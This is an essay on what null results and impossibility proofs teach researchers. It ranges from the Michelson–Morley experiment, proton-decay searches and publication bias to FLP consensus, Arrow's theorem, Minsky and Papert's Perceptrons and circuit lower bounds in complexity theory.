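Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in a medium called the ether, which filled all of space. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. If the ether stays at rest while the Earth moves through it, light should take slightly longer to travel back and forth along the direction of motion than to travel the same distance back and forth across it.

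In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested this in Cleveland. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths to mirrors and back, and let them overlap. The overlapping beams form a pattern of bright and dark stripes, called fringes, and a delay of one wavelength in either beam moves the pattern by one fringe. Turning the apparatus by a quarter circle swaps the roles of the two paths, so the pattern should move by

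$$\frac{2L}{\lambda}\,\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

fringes, where L is the length of each path, λ the wavelength of the light, v the speed of the Earth and c the speed of light. Extra mirrors folded the paths to give an L of about 11 metres. With v/c equal to 1/10,000 and a wavelength of 0.55 thousandths of a millimetre, the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley concluded that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of that, or 0.02 of a fringe, and probably less than a fortieth.

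Michelson got a null result with a smaller instrument in 1881, but it persuaded few people. That instrument's light paths were only 1.2 metres long, so the expected shift was about 0.04 of a fringe, roughly twice his measurement error. He had also predicted twice the correct shift, because he overlooked how the Earth's motion affects the crosswise beam. The 1887 instrument had paths nine times as long and rested on a sandstone block floating in mercury, which let it turn smoothly.

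The later result limits the Earth's speed through the ether less tightly than it limits the fringe shift, because the shift depends on the square of the speed. Michelson and Morley could conclude only that this speed was probably less than a sixth of the Earth's orbital speed and certainly less than a quarter. The Sun's motion might also by chance have cancelled the Earth's in July, when they took their measurements. They planned to repeat the experiment every three months but never did. Other physicists later repeated it in different seasons and with much greater precision.

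The result contradicted the combination of a stationary ether and ordinary mechanics, so physicists could choose which part to change, as with a no-go theorem. George Stokes had suggested decades earlier that the Earth drags the nearby ether along, but Hendrik Lorentz had shown that this idea could not properly account for the small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of the stars. George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 proposed instead that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion. A shrinkage of five parts in a billion would exactly cancel the expected delay.

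Others could test this idea, though it may sound like an excuse. If motion through the ether shrank glass, the glass should split a ray of light in two, as some crystals do. Lord Rayleigh looked for this in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904, and neither found it. Lorentz then adjusted his theory further, until it made motion through the ether practically impossible to detect. In 1905 Einstein started from this impossibility and no longer needed the ether.

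### Waiting for protons to decay

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that unites the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces under a symmetry called SU(5). According to this theory, protons decay after an average of roughly 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old, but because decay is random, physicists can look for it by watching a huge number of protons for a few years.

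The largest such experiment, Super-Kamiokande, is a tank under a mountain in Japan that holds 50,000 tonnes of purified water and is lined with more than 11,000 light sensors. If a proton decayed into a positron and a neutral pion, the pion would turn into two photons almost at once. The sensors would record up to three rings of light, with a total energy matching the proton's mass.

The strictest search for this decay, from 2020, covered the equivalent of 450,000 tonnes of water watched for one year, and it found none. That much water gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> proton-years. The analysis would recognize about 40 per cent of such decays. Physicists usually state these limits at 90 per cent confidence, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 2.3. The average lifetime for this kind of decay must therefore be at least about

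$$\frac{0.4\times1.5\times10^{35}}{2.3}\approx2.6\times10^{34}\text{ years}$$

which is close to the published limit of 2.4 × 10<sup>34</sup> years.

Other decays are harder to recognize. The newest result, *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), covers decay into a positron and an invisible, massless particle. Its limit is 1.72 × 10<sup>33</sup> years, fourteen times weaker, although the amount of data is similar. A lone positron looks much like the trace of an atmospheric neutrino, so some decays could be mistaken for neutrino events. For decay into a neutrino and a charged pion, *Search for nucleon decay via $p\rightarrow\nu\pi^{+}$ and $n\rightarrow\nu\pi^{0}$* (2025) gives a limit of only 3.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> years.

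In the 1980s, a detector in an Ohio salt mine ruled out Georgi and Glashow's original theory by raising the lower limit on the proton's lifetime well above 10<sup>31</sup> years. Theorists kept the idea of unification and changed the details. The predicted lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass of the hypothetical particles that cause the decay, so particles ten times heavier make protons last ten thousand times longer. Supersymmetric versions of the theory involve heavier particles, which made the decay into a positron and a pion too rare to detect. But they also predict a decay into a kaon and an antineutrino, and Super-Kamiokande excluded many of the simplest versions by finding no such decays. Theories based on larger symmetries are still compatible with all the limits.

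No single limit can refute unification in general, because theorists can usually choose heavier particles. But the search for proton decay also required physicists to study atmospheric neutrinos, which can produce similar signals. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande team found that these neutrinos change from one type to another on their way through the Earth, which is possible only if neutrinos have mass.

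### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Physicists usually report a null result as a limit on the size of an effect. In medicine and the social sciences, researchers more often report whether a result is statistically significant. A result is conventionally significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in fewer than 5 per cent of studies. People often take a result that is not significant as evidence that there is no effect. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (August 2026) reported that researchers still draw this conclusion too quickly in their papers.

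Whether this is justified depends on the study's power, the probability of a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Power plays the same role as d in the search for newts. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50 to 60 per cent. A trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 without it has a power of about 17 per cent, so it will probably miss the effect. Reaching a power of 80 per cent takes almost 400 patients in each group.

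Many studies are closer to the small trial. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, use an estimate of 25 per cent for the average power of tests in political science. They also assume, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses tested are true. On these figures, 80 per cent of all tests should give null results and, by Bayes' rule, about 70 per cent of those null results would miss a real effect. With a power of 95 per cent, that share would fall to 14 per cent.

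To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher first has to decide what counts as negligible, preferably before seeing the data. In a drug trial that measures recovery rates, this might be any difference of less than 5 percentage points. An equivalence test then separately tests the claim that the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 points or more and the claim that it lowers the rate by 5 points or more. If the researcher can reject both claims, they can conclude that the effect is negligible.

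The researcher checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. Suppose that half the patients recover in both groups. With 50 patients per group, the interval runs from about −16 to +16, so the drug could still be very useful or quite harmful. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about −3.7 to +3.7, and the researcher can rule out any difference that matters. Briggs and colleagues found such claims in only 0.42 per cent of the abstracts of statistical articles in political science.

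### Results that stay in the drawer

Null results are also hard to use because many are never published. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could count the unpublished ones because a US programme called TESS keeps a list of the survey experiments it pays for. They traced what happened to 221 studies from 2002 to 2012. TESS had reviewed every proposal and required adequate statistical power, so the null results were not simply the products of poor studies.

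About 60 per cent of the studies with strong support for their hypotheses were published, compared with about 20 per cent of those with null results. Most of the gap arose because the researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results, compared with 4 per cent of the strong ones. Of 26 researchers who explained why, 15 thought that a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Two others eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

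This kind of selection makes effects look larger than they are. In the drug trial with 50 patients per group, only a difference of about 20 points or more is significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every trial that finds a significant benefit overestimates it by a factor of about two or more, and so will a reader who sees only those trials.

Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026) points out that people often blame missing results on peer review or on authors' fear of it. The TESS studies support the second explanation more. For *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023), Moniz, Druckman and Freese surveyed researchers who had applied to the programme between 2012 and 2018. Among those with funding, the share of null results left unwritten had fallen to 28 per cent, and 46 per cent of null results had been accepted for publication, compared with 75 per cent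 of significant results. Journals had accepted about four fifths of the papers these researchers submitted, whether or not the result was significant.

That does not fully rule out bias by the journals, because authors may have submitted only their most convincing null results. Authors also have some reason to fear that journals will reject null results. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by a US research institute in which 180 of 215 neuroscience journals did not explicitly welcome null studies.

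Recent counts of published null results differ widely between fields. In political science, Briggs and colleagues used a language model to classify the abstracts of almost 40,000 statistical articles and found that 94 per cent reported a significant result, while 1.7 per cent reported only null results. If 80 per cent of tests give null results and each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find nothing significant.

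In economics, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, traced 5,057 hypotheses that researchers had registered between 2015 and 2017. Only 42 per cent had public results eight or nine years later. But 64 per cent of those results were null, and there was little sign that null results were more likely to be missing. This may be compatible with the count by Briggs and colleagues, who looked at what authors mention in their abstracts. A null result reported only in a table is still public. The economists had also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to drop one without anyone noticing.

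### Deciding before the results are in

The strongest remedy so far is to decide about publication before anyone knows the result. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the research question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals now offer it. R&D World's *Nature opens its anti-publications-bias format to all fields* reports that *Nature* has extended the format to every field the journal covers.

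*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for claims they doubt, for example when they repeat someone else's experiment. But 96 per cent is hard to believe in any case, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, the studies would need an average power of 96 per cent to confirm so many.

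Registering a plan seems to help less when no journal has promised to publish the results. In political science, 6.3 per cent of preregistered articles reported only null results in their abstracts, more than three times the overall share but still far below a third. Reminders also have limited effects. When Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues contacted economists directly about their missing results, the share of hypotheses with public results rose by 6.2 percentage points, while raising awareness alone made no significant difference.

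Registered Reports take longer than ordinary papers and are less suited to exploratory work, so Curry and colleagues also want to change the incentives for other research. They suggest that funders require applicants to report every outcome of their earlier grants, including null results, and that journals and archives accept short reports that don't have to tell a complete story.

They also concede that researchers can have good reasons to abandon a null result. Experiments go wrong in many ways, and someone who has lost faith in an idea may see little point in running extra checks to show whether the method could have detected the effect. Without those checks, other researchers cannot tell whether the null result came from a thorough search or a cursory one.

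## What researchers do once something is proved impossible

A researcher who drops an idea after a null result may be giving up too early. An impossibility proof removes that risk for every method it covers, so researchers can act on it with more confidence. It can end a search, show which assumption to change, force a choice between goals, or show where a discovery must lie.

### An algorithm that could not work

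A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step from one point to another in such a grid is very hard, and many codes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on that difficulty. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), a draft by Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services dated 31 July, describes a quantum algorithm that would find nearly shortest steps in polynomial time. Cryptographers took the claim seriously. Security consultant Ivezic (2026) recalls in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* that an earlier algorithm of Simon's led Peter Shor to his method for breaking the codes now in use.

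Oded Regev had shown in 2004 how to reduce lattice problems to the dihedral coset problem, which Simon's algorithm was supposed to solve. The task is to find a secret whole number s between 0 and N − 1, where N = 2<sup>n</sup>. After a standard first step, the solver has many quantum bits, or qubits. Each comes with a known random number k, its label, and is in the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle+e^{2\pi i\,ks/N}\,|1\rangle\right)$$

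This is a combination of 0 and 1 in which the secret affects only an angle, equal to ks/N of a full turn. No measurement can read the angle off a single qubit, so an algorithm has to combine many qubits.

Within two weeks, other cryptographers had found gaps in Simon's proof. The cryptographer Daniel Apon concluded that one of the lemmas was false, and Simon posted a revised draft to defend it. People kept trying to repair the argument because a theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap, as Wantzel's was.

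On 15 August 2026, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself cannot work, however anyone analyses it. It cannot find even the last binary digit of s noticeably better than guessing, because its steps depend almost entirely on the first third of each label's binary digits.

To see why this is fatal, suppose n = 30, so that N is about a billion, and s is a third of N. Someone who knows only the first 10 binary digits of a label could be wrong about k by up to 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million. The angle could then be off by as much as 350,000 full turns, so it could be anything, and the qubit is no more informative than a coin toss. An algorithm that ignores the other 20 digits has the same problem, even though the solver has them.

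Gupte and colleagues also released a computer-checked version of their proof. According to the cryptographer Bernstein (2026), it shows that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its probability of success, is at least 2<sup>n/9</sup>. Repeating the algorithm until it succeeds would therefore take exponential time. Two days later, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, supplied proofs for four lemmas but noted that these do not by themselves show that the algorithm is correct. Simon added a note and a revision in October. Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result.

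The theorem covers many algorithms besides Simon's, but not all. It means that anyone who follows Regev's plan will probably need to use the labels extensively in the later stage, when the algorithm erases leftover information. Ivezic reports that Gupte and colleagues know of no repair that gets around their theorem, although they do not claim that none exists.

The theorem also did not show that lattices are safe from quantum computers. In November, Anthropic announced a different quantum algorithm, which exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that for the simplest families its running time is d raised to a power that grows with log d, where d is the size of each structured part. This is far below exponential. Still, CIRG estimates that even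 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of what an attack on codes in use needs. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when d is much larger than the 256 to 1,024 that the standards use.

### Agreement between unreliable computers

Banks keep copies of their records on several machines, which have to agree on matters such as whether a payment went through. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements for this kind of agreement: every working machine must eventually decide on a value, they must all decide on the same one, and a working machine must have proposed it.

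In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol (one without random choices) can guarantee that machines will reach agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and one machine may crash. The theorem settled a dispute that had gone on for five to ten years, according to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*. When a machine is silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. They may wait for ever if they wait for it, but if they go on without it, it may already have decided differently.

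The proof constructs an order of deliveries that keeps any such protocol undecided for ever. A situation consists of the state of every machine and all undelivered messages. It is open if the machines could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on when messages arrive, and settled if only one result is possible.

At least one starting situation is open. Suppose none is, so the proposals alone determine the result. If every machine proposes 0, the result must be 0, and if every machine proposes 1, it must be 1. As the proposals change from 0 to 1, one machine at a time, some machine's change must therefore change the result. But if that machine crashes before it sends anything, the other machines have the same information in both situations, so they reach the same result, which is a contradiction.

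The next step is to show that an open situation can stay open after any waiting message m arrives, if necessary by delivering other messages first. Suppose instead that the arrival of m always settles the result. Since both results are still possible, there must be a situation in which delivering m at once settles the result as 0, while delivering some other message m′ just before m settles it as 1 (or the other way around). If m and m′ go to different machines, the system ends up in the same state in either order, so the results cannot differ.

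If both messages go to the same machine, that machine can stay silent for a while. The others have to decide without it, because it might have crashed. Afterwards, m can still reach the silent machine either before or after m′. One order was supposed to lead to 0 and the other to 1, but the other machines have already decided, so one of these outcomes is impossible.

Repeating this step, always with the message that has waited longest, gives an endless run in which every message arrives and no machine crashes, but no machine decides. The protocol fails in this run only because it must also be able to handle a crash.

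*Fischer-Lynch-Paterson Impossibility Result* (2021), a short summary of the proof, identifies complete asynchrony as the crucial assumption. The machines have no synchronized clocks, and nothing limits their relative speeds or the delay of a message. Real networks are rarely that bad, and Fischer and colleagues pointed out that solutions exist when timing is reliable. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer described protocols for conditions in between, where delays can be of any length for an unknown period but messages eventually start to arrive within some time limit. The machines never decide on different values, even while delays are long, but they may be unable to decide until the network improves. Paxos and Raft, two protocols that many databases use, involve the same trade-off.

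Another way around the impossibility is to let the machines toss coins, as Michael Ben-Or proposed in 1983. In each round, the machines exchange their current values, and any machine that doesn't find a clear enough majority picks its next value at random. Eventually, enough of these random values agree by chance. A run could still go on forever, but the probability of that is zero.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg studied what information about crashes machines would need to reach agreement. They imagined a failure detector, a component that gives each machine a list, possibly mistaken, of other machines that have crashed. If more than half the machines keep working, agreement is possible as long as, from some moment on, every working machine's list includes all the crashed machines and at least one working machine is on none of these lists. No one can build such a detector in a completely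 asynchronous network, since that would contradict the theorem. In practice, engineers use time limits and lengthen them after a false alarm, which works if delays eventually stay within some limit.

Lynch returned to the subject in a 1989 survey, *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, and asked what such results are good for. Her most obvious answer was that people learn from them when to stop looking for better algorithms. But she expected most system builders to carry on anyway, because their goals are flexible and they may settle, for instance, for a system that works with high enough probability. Because of the theorem, they then have to say more clearly what their system achieves. Her description fits later practice, since nobody who runs Paxos promises a decision within a fixed time on a network with no limit on message delays.

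### Voting without a perfect rule

System builders gave up little by assuming that messages eventually arrive on time. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting leaves a harder choice, because people want a voting rule to meet each of its conditions.

Suppose that three councillors have to decide what to build on an empty site, and rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
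|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | library | park | school |
| Ben | park | school | library |
| Cara | school | library | park |

Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, Ann and Ben prefer the park to the school, and Ben and Cara prefer the school to the library. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If each of three voters picks one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent.

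Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid the problem. Such a rule takes the voters' rankings of three or more options and produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties. He set these conditions:

- The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y.
- The collective order of x and y must depend only on how each voter orders those two.
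- No voter may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

No rule meets all four. The proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Call a group of voters decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever all the group's members do. The condition about unanimous preferences makes the group of all voters decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts, G and H. Suppose everyone in G ranks three options x, y, z; everyone in H ranks them y, z, x; and all the remaining voters rank them z, x, y.

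Since G and H both prefer y to z, the collective ranking puts y above z. If it also puts y above x, then H has prevailed over everyone else on x and y. Otherwise, x ranks at least as high as y and therefore above z, so G has prevailed over everyone else on x and z.

A group that prevails on one pair in this way is decisive on every pair. Suppose that G prevails on x over z, and take a fourth option w. Let G rank x above z and z above w, and let everyone else rank z above both x and w. The collective ranking puts x above z because G prevails, and z above w because everyone agrees, so it puts x above w. The others could order x and w either way, and the collective order of x and w may depend only on how individuals order those two, so G prevails on x over w whatever the others think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, including when there are only three options. Every decisive group of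 two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leads to a single dictator.

Each way around the impossibility has a drawback. Councillors who stay with majority votes can compare the options one pair at a time, but then the order of the votes may determine the winner, which lets whoever sets the agenda choose the outcome. If Ann, Ben and Cara first choose between the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the school. If they start with the park and the school, the park wins and then loses to the library.

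Counting points means giving up the condition that only the order of x and y should matter. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Three voters rank the options park, library, school, and two rank them library, school, park. The library wins with 7 points, against 6 for the park. If those two voters move the school to the bottom, the park gets 8 points and wins, although no voter has changed the order of the park and the library. Voters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they really would.

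Researchers can also limit the rankings the rule has to handle, as in the forest planning case described earlier, but nobody can guarantee that voters' preferences will follow a single scale. Voters could instead score each option from 0 to 10. This supplies information that Arrow's rankings leave out, but adding the scores makes sense only if one person's 7 means about the same as another's.

Arrow's theorem rules out only a voting rule that never breaks any of the four conditions. Most voting rules still work well in many cases, and the theorem does not show that they are all equally bad. The best condition to give up depends on the vote, and the theorem does not identify it. For example, cycles may hardly matter to a committee whose members mostly agree. A rule that rewards insincere rankings is risky when the stakes are high.

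### An experiment that was bound to find something

An impossibility result can also predict a discovery, as Wang's link between undecidability and aperiodic tiles did. Particle physicists used such an argument to support building the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the mechanism that gives some other particles their mass. Theory did not predict the Higgs boson's own mass, and many physicists doubted that it existed.

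In 1977, Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated what happens when two W bosons, which carry the weak force, collide at high energy. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability that they scatter keeps growing with energy and exceeds 1 at around 1 TeV (roughly the energy in the mass of a thousand protons). A probability can't exceed 1, so something must stop the growth. Either a Higgs boson lighter than about 1 TeV cancels it, or the weak force becomes strong at these energies and new phenomena appear. An experiment that explored this range thoroughly would therefore find either the Higgs boson or those new phenomena. In 2012, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, with a mass about an eighth of the limit.

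The philosopher Enno Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, analyses why this kind of argument is persuasive. Let O₁ be the hoped-for outcome of an experiment, O₂ the alternative, and G the gain in knowledge from each. The expected gain is

$$P(O_1)\,G(O_1)+P(O_2)\,G(O_2)$$

A no-lose theorem shows that the two probabilities add to nearly 1, and the argument for the experiment works if both gains are large. Suppose finding the Higgs boson is worth 10 units and excluding it is worth 8. A physicist who is 90 per cent sure it exists expects a gain of 9.8, and one who gives it only a 20 per cent chance still expects 8.4. If excluding it were worth only 1 unit, they would expect 9.1 and 2.8, and would probably disagree about whether to build the machine. Fischer doubts that anyone can put real numbers into the formula, but it shows how believers and sceptics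 can support the same experiment.

He sets three conditions for a good no-lose argument. The experiment must be feasible at a reasonable cost, the assumptions behind the theorem must be plausible, and every possible outcome must matter. The argument about the Higgs boson met all three. It relied on the rule that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which is about as safe as any assumption in physics.

A similar argument for supersymmetry was weaker. Without new particles, the Standard Model (the current theory of matter) needs a very precise cancellation between large numbers to keep the Higgs boson light. In 1988, Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice assumed that nature does not rely on too precise a cancellation and calculated how heavy supersymmetric particles could be. But no theory determines how much precision is too much. When the collider found no such particles, physicists adjusted the limit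 several times, and many now doubt the assumption. The searches excluded some supersymmetric theories but neither confirmed nor refuted the general idea, so the outcome was less valuable than the argument had led physicists to expect.

A sound no-lose theorem can help people who disagree about what an experiment will find, but it cannot settle whether the experiment is worth its cost, because people may also disagree about how much the findings matter. Physicists had also applied the Higgs argument to an American machine, the Superconducting Super Collider. Solid-state physicists criticized the project because they saw their own research as underfunded, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

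The proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, whose planners look some 70 years ahead, has no comparable theorem to support it. The philosopher Michela Massimi argues in its defence that physics often advances by ruling out possibilities. Fischer replies that ruling out a possibility is worth a lot only if the possibility was plausible. However, he does not want to require a no-lose theorem for every experiment, because that would favour fields with strong theories over exploratory experiments. He seems right, since such a theorem can only identify places to look that existing theory already covers.

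### When a theorem stops too much

Researchers can also abandon work that a theorem does not rule out. The Coleman–Mandula theorem ended most of the search for a symmetry that turned out to be possible, and von Neumann's proof discouraged work on hidden variables for decades. Research on neural networks may have suffered similarly.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about simple learning machines. The simplest perceptron has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ax + by exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, where a and b are adjustable weights. No choice of weights and threshold makes it output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. To output 1 when only one input is 1, whichever it is, both a and b must exceed t. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the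 perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

Two layers are enough to solve the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 only if the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. Their theorems concerned limited kinds of perceptron, but they also wrote that they expected it would be fruitless to extend the approach to many layers. They presented this as a judgement for others to test, but many readers treated it as if it had been proved.

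Funding and interest declined in the following years, and people often blame the book. The evidence for this is mixed. Computers were slow, and researchers had no widely known method for training several layers until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized one in 1986, so progress might have been slow even without the book. But the field needed such a method, and the theorems gave no reason to stop looking for one. Nobody can measure how much research such misreadings prevent, because projects that never start leave even less of a record than null results that nobody writes up.

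## Why it is hard to prove that no fast method exists

Minsky and Papert's readers mistook an expectation for a theorem. People easily make the same mistake about speed when they take the lack of a known fast method as proof that none exists. A high enough lower bound on the time a problem requires would rule out a fast method, but such bounds are among the hardest results in computer science to prove. The difficulty depends mainly on how much freedom the solver has.

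### Sorting with few permitted steps

A method that sorts n items only by comparing two at a time is tightly restricted. It needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, as shown earlier by counting the possible orders. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2). For large n, it is close to n log₂ n.

Merge sort nearly reaches this limit. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items. For a million items, the limit is about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort never needs more than 19 million.

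The count also applies to typical lists, unlike most worst-case results. With 18 comparisons, a method can sort at most 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items, or about 7 per cent.

The same bound applies to checking whether a list contains a repeated item. Suppose all the items are different and the method never compares two that would be neighbours in sorted order. If those two were equal, every other comparison would give the same result, so the method would miss the repeat. It therefore has to compare all such neighbours, which reveals the complete order.

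These arguments work because comparisons are the method's only source of information. A computer can also add items together, look at their digits or use them as addresses in memory. Proving a lower bound for methods that can use any of a computer's operations needs a different argument.

### Shannon's count

Theorists often study circuits instead of programs. A Boolean circuit takes n bits as input and consists of gates, each of which takes two bits, from the input or from earlier gates, and produces a new bit by a fixed rule such as "and". The last gate gives the answer. Every polynomial-time algorithm translates into circuits with polynomially many gates, one circuit for each input size. If some problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates, P and NP are different.

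In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost every function needs an enormous circuit. Take functions of 20 bits. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 inputs, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> functions. Now count the circuits with 30,000 gates. Each gate has 16 possible rules and at most 30,020 choices for each of its two inputs, so the number of circuits is at most

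$$(16\times30{,}020^2)^{30{,}000}\approx2^{1{,}012{,}400}$$

Fewer than one function in 2<sup>36,000</sup> therefore has a circuit this small. In general, almost all functions of n bits need roughly 2<sup>n</sup>/n gates.

The counting argument does not identify any of these functions. A function chosen at random is almost certainly hard, but nobody knows how to prove that the chosen function is hard. To prove that P and NP are different, theorists need a lower bound for an explicit function, such as a particular problem in NP.

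For a long time, researchers' main tool was to fix inputs one at a time. If one input is always 0, the gates that read it become simpler and some of them disappear. If researchers can always find an input that, once fixed, removes three gates and leaves a function of the same kind, then a circuit with n input bits must have at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum proved a lower bound of about 3n in 1984, and Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang reached about 3.1n in 2022 with a much more complicated case analysis. For 20 input bits, 3.1n is 62 gates.

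The record lower bound passed every constant multiple of n in November 2026, and at first nobody seems to have noticed. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found the new bound inside a long OpenAI preprint about multiplying matrices. Under this bound, a circuit that checks a list for repeats needs at least n(log n)<sup>a</sup> gates, for some positive constant a. OpenAI had used the bound as a step towards another theorem, and its computer check of that theorem does not fully cover the step. A separate preprint on the circuit bound followed on 4 December.

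The new bound is still tiny compared with Shannon's. If a were 0.1, for example, (log₂ n)<sup>a</sup> would not exceed 3.1 until n had more than 80,000 binary digits. Proving P ≠ NP this way requires a bound that eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Theorists have proved much larger bounds for restricted circuits. Constant-depth circuits, for example, have a fixed limit on how many gates lie between the input and the answer, although each "and" or "or" gate may read any number of bits. In the 1980s several groups proved that such circuits need exponentially many gates to tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. One way to prove this is to fix most of the inputs at random. The output of a small constant-depth circuit then usually no longer depends on the remaining inputs, but whether the number of 1s is odd still depends on all of them, so the circuit cannot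 compute it.

Computational Complexity (2024), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes a similar result for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved that such circuits, at constant depth, need more than polynomially many gates to compute one entry of the product of a slowly growing number of matrices. Without the limit on depth, a small circuit can do this.

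### The first barrier: relativization

Theorists repeatedly failed to extend such results to P versus NP, so they examined their methods. They found three barriers, each showing that a family of proof techniques cannot settle the question.

Diagonal arguments, like the one for the halting problem, can prove that some problems take a long time to solve. A program with n³ steps can simulate any program that uses only n² and then give the opposite answer, so extra time makes more problems solvable. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why such arguments are not enough to settle P versus NP.

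Researchers imagined giving every machine an oracle, a device that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. With some oracles, P and NP become equal. For example, an oracle for the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is so powerful that a certificate to check gives no further advantage.

With other oracles, P and NP differ. Suppose the oracle holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. If it does, any such string is a certificate, which can be checked with one question to the oracle. But an algorithm without a certificate has to check strings one by one. For n = 100, an algorithm limited to n³ questions can check only a million of about 10<sup>30</sup> strings.

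The list's author can exploit this by running the algorithm and answering "no" to every question. If the algorithm concludes that the list has no string of length 100, the author adds one that the algorithm did not ask about. If it concludes that there is one, the author adds none. Repeating this for every polynomial-time algorithm, each at its own sufficiently large length, produces a list for which every such algorithm gives a wrong answer.

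A purely diagonal proof runs programs without examining how they work, so it would work equally well for machines with an oracle. Such a proof cannot show that P ≠ NP, because it would also show this for machines with the first kind of oracle, where P = NP. It cannot show that P = NP either, because P ≠ NP for machines with the second kind. In an essay on no-go theorems, Lipton and Kenneth Regan explain that a successful proof must therefore use the details of how machines compute.

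One reader of Lipton's earlier essay explained that the barrier allows a proof to use any amount of simulation, provided that at least one step does something else. This is more accurate than the version the reader recalled from a professor, who overstated the barrier as advice not to attempt proofs by direct simulation.

### The second barrier: natural proofs

The proofs about shallow circuits depend on how circuits work, so the relativization barrier does not apply to them. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another reason why nobody had managed to extend these proofs to all circuits.

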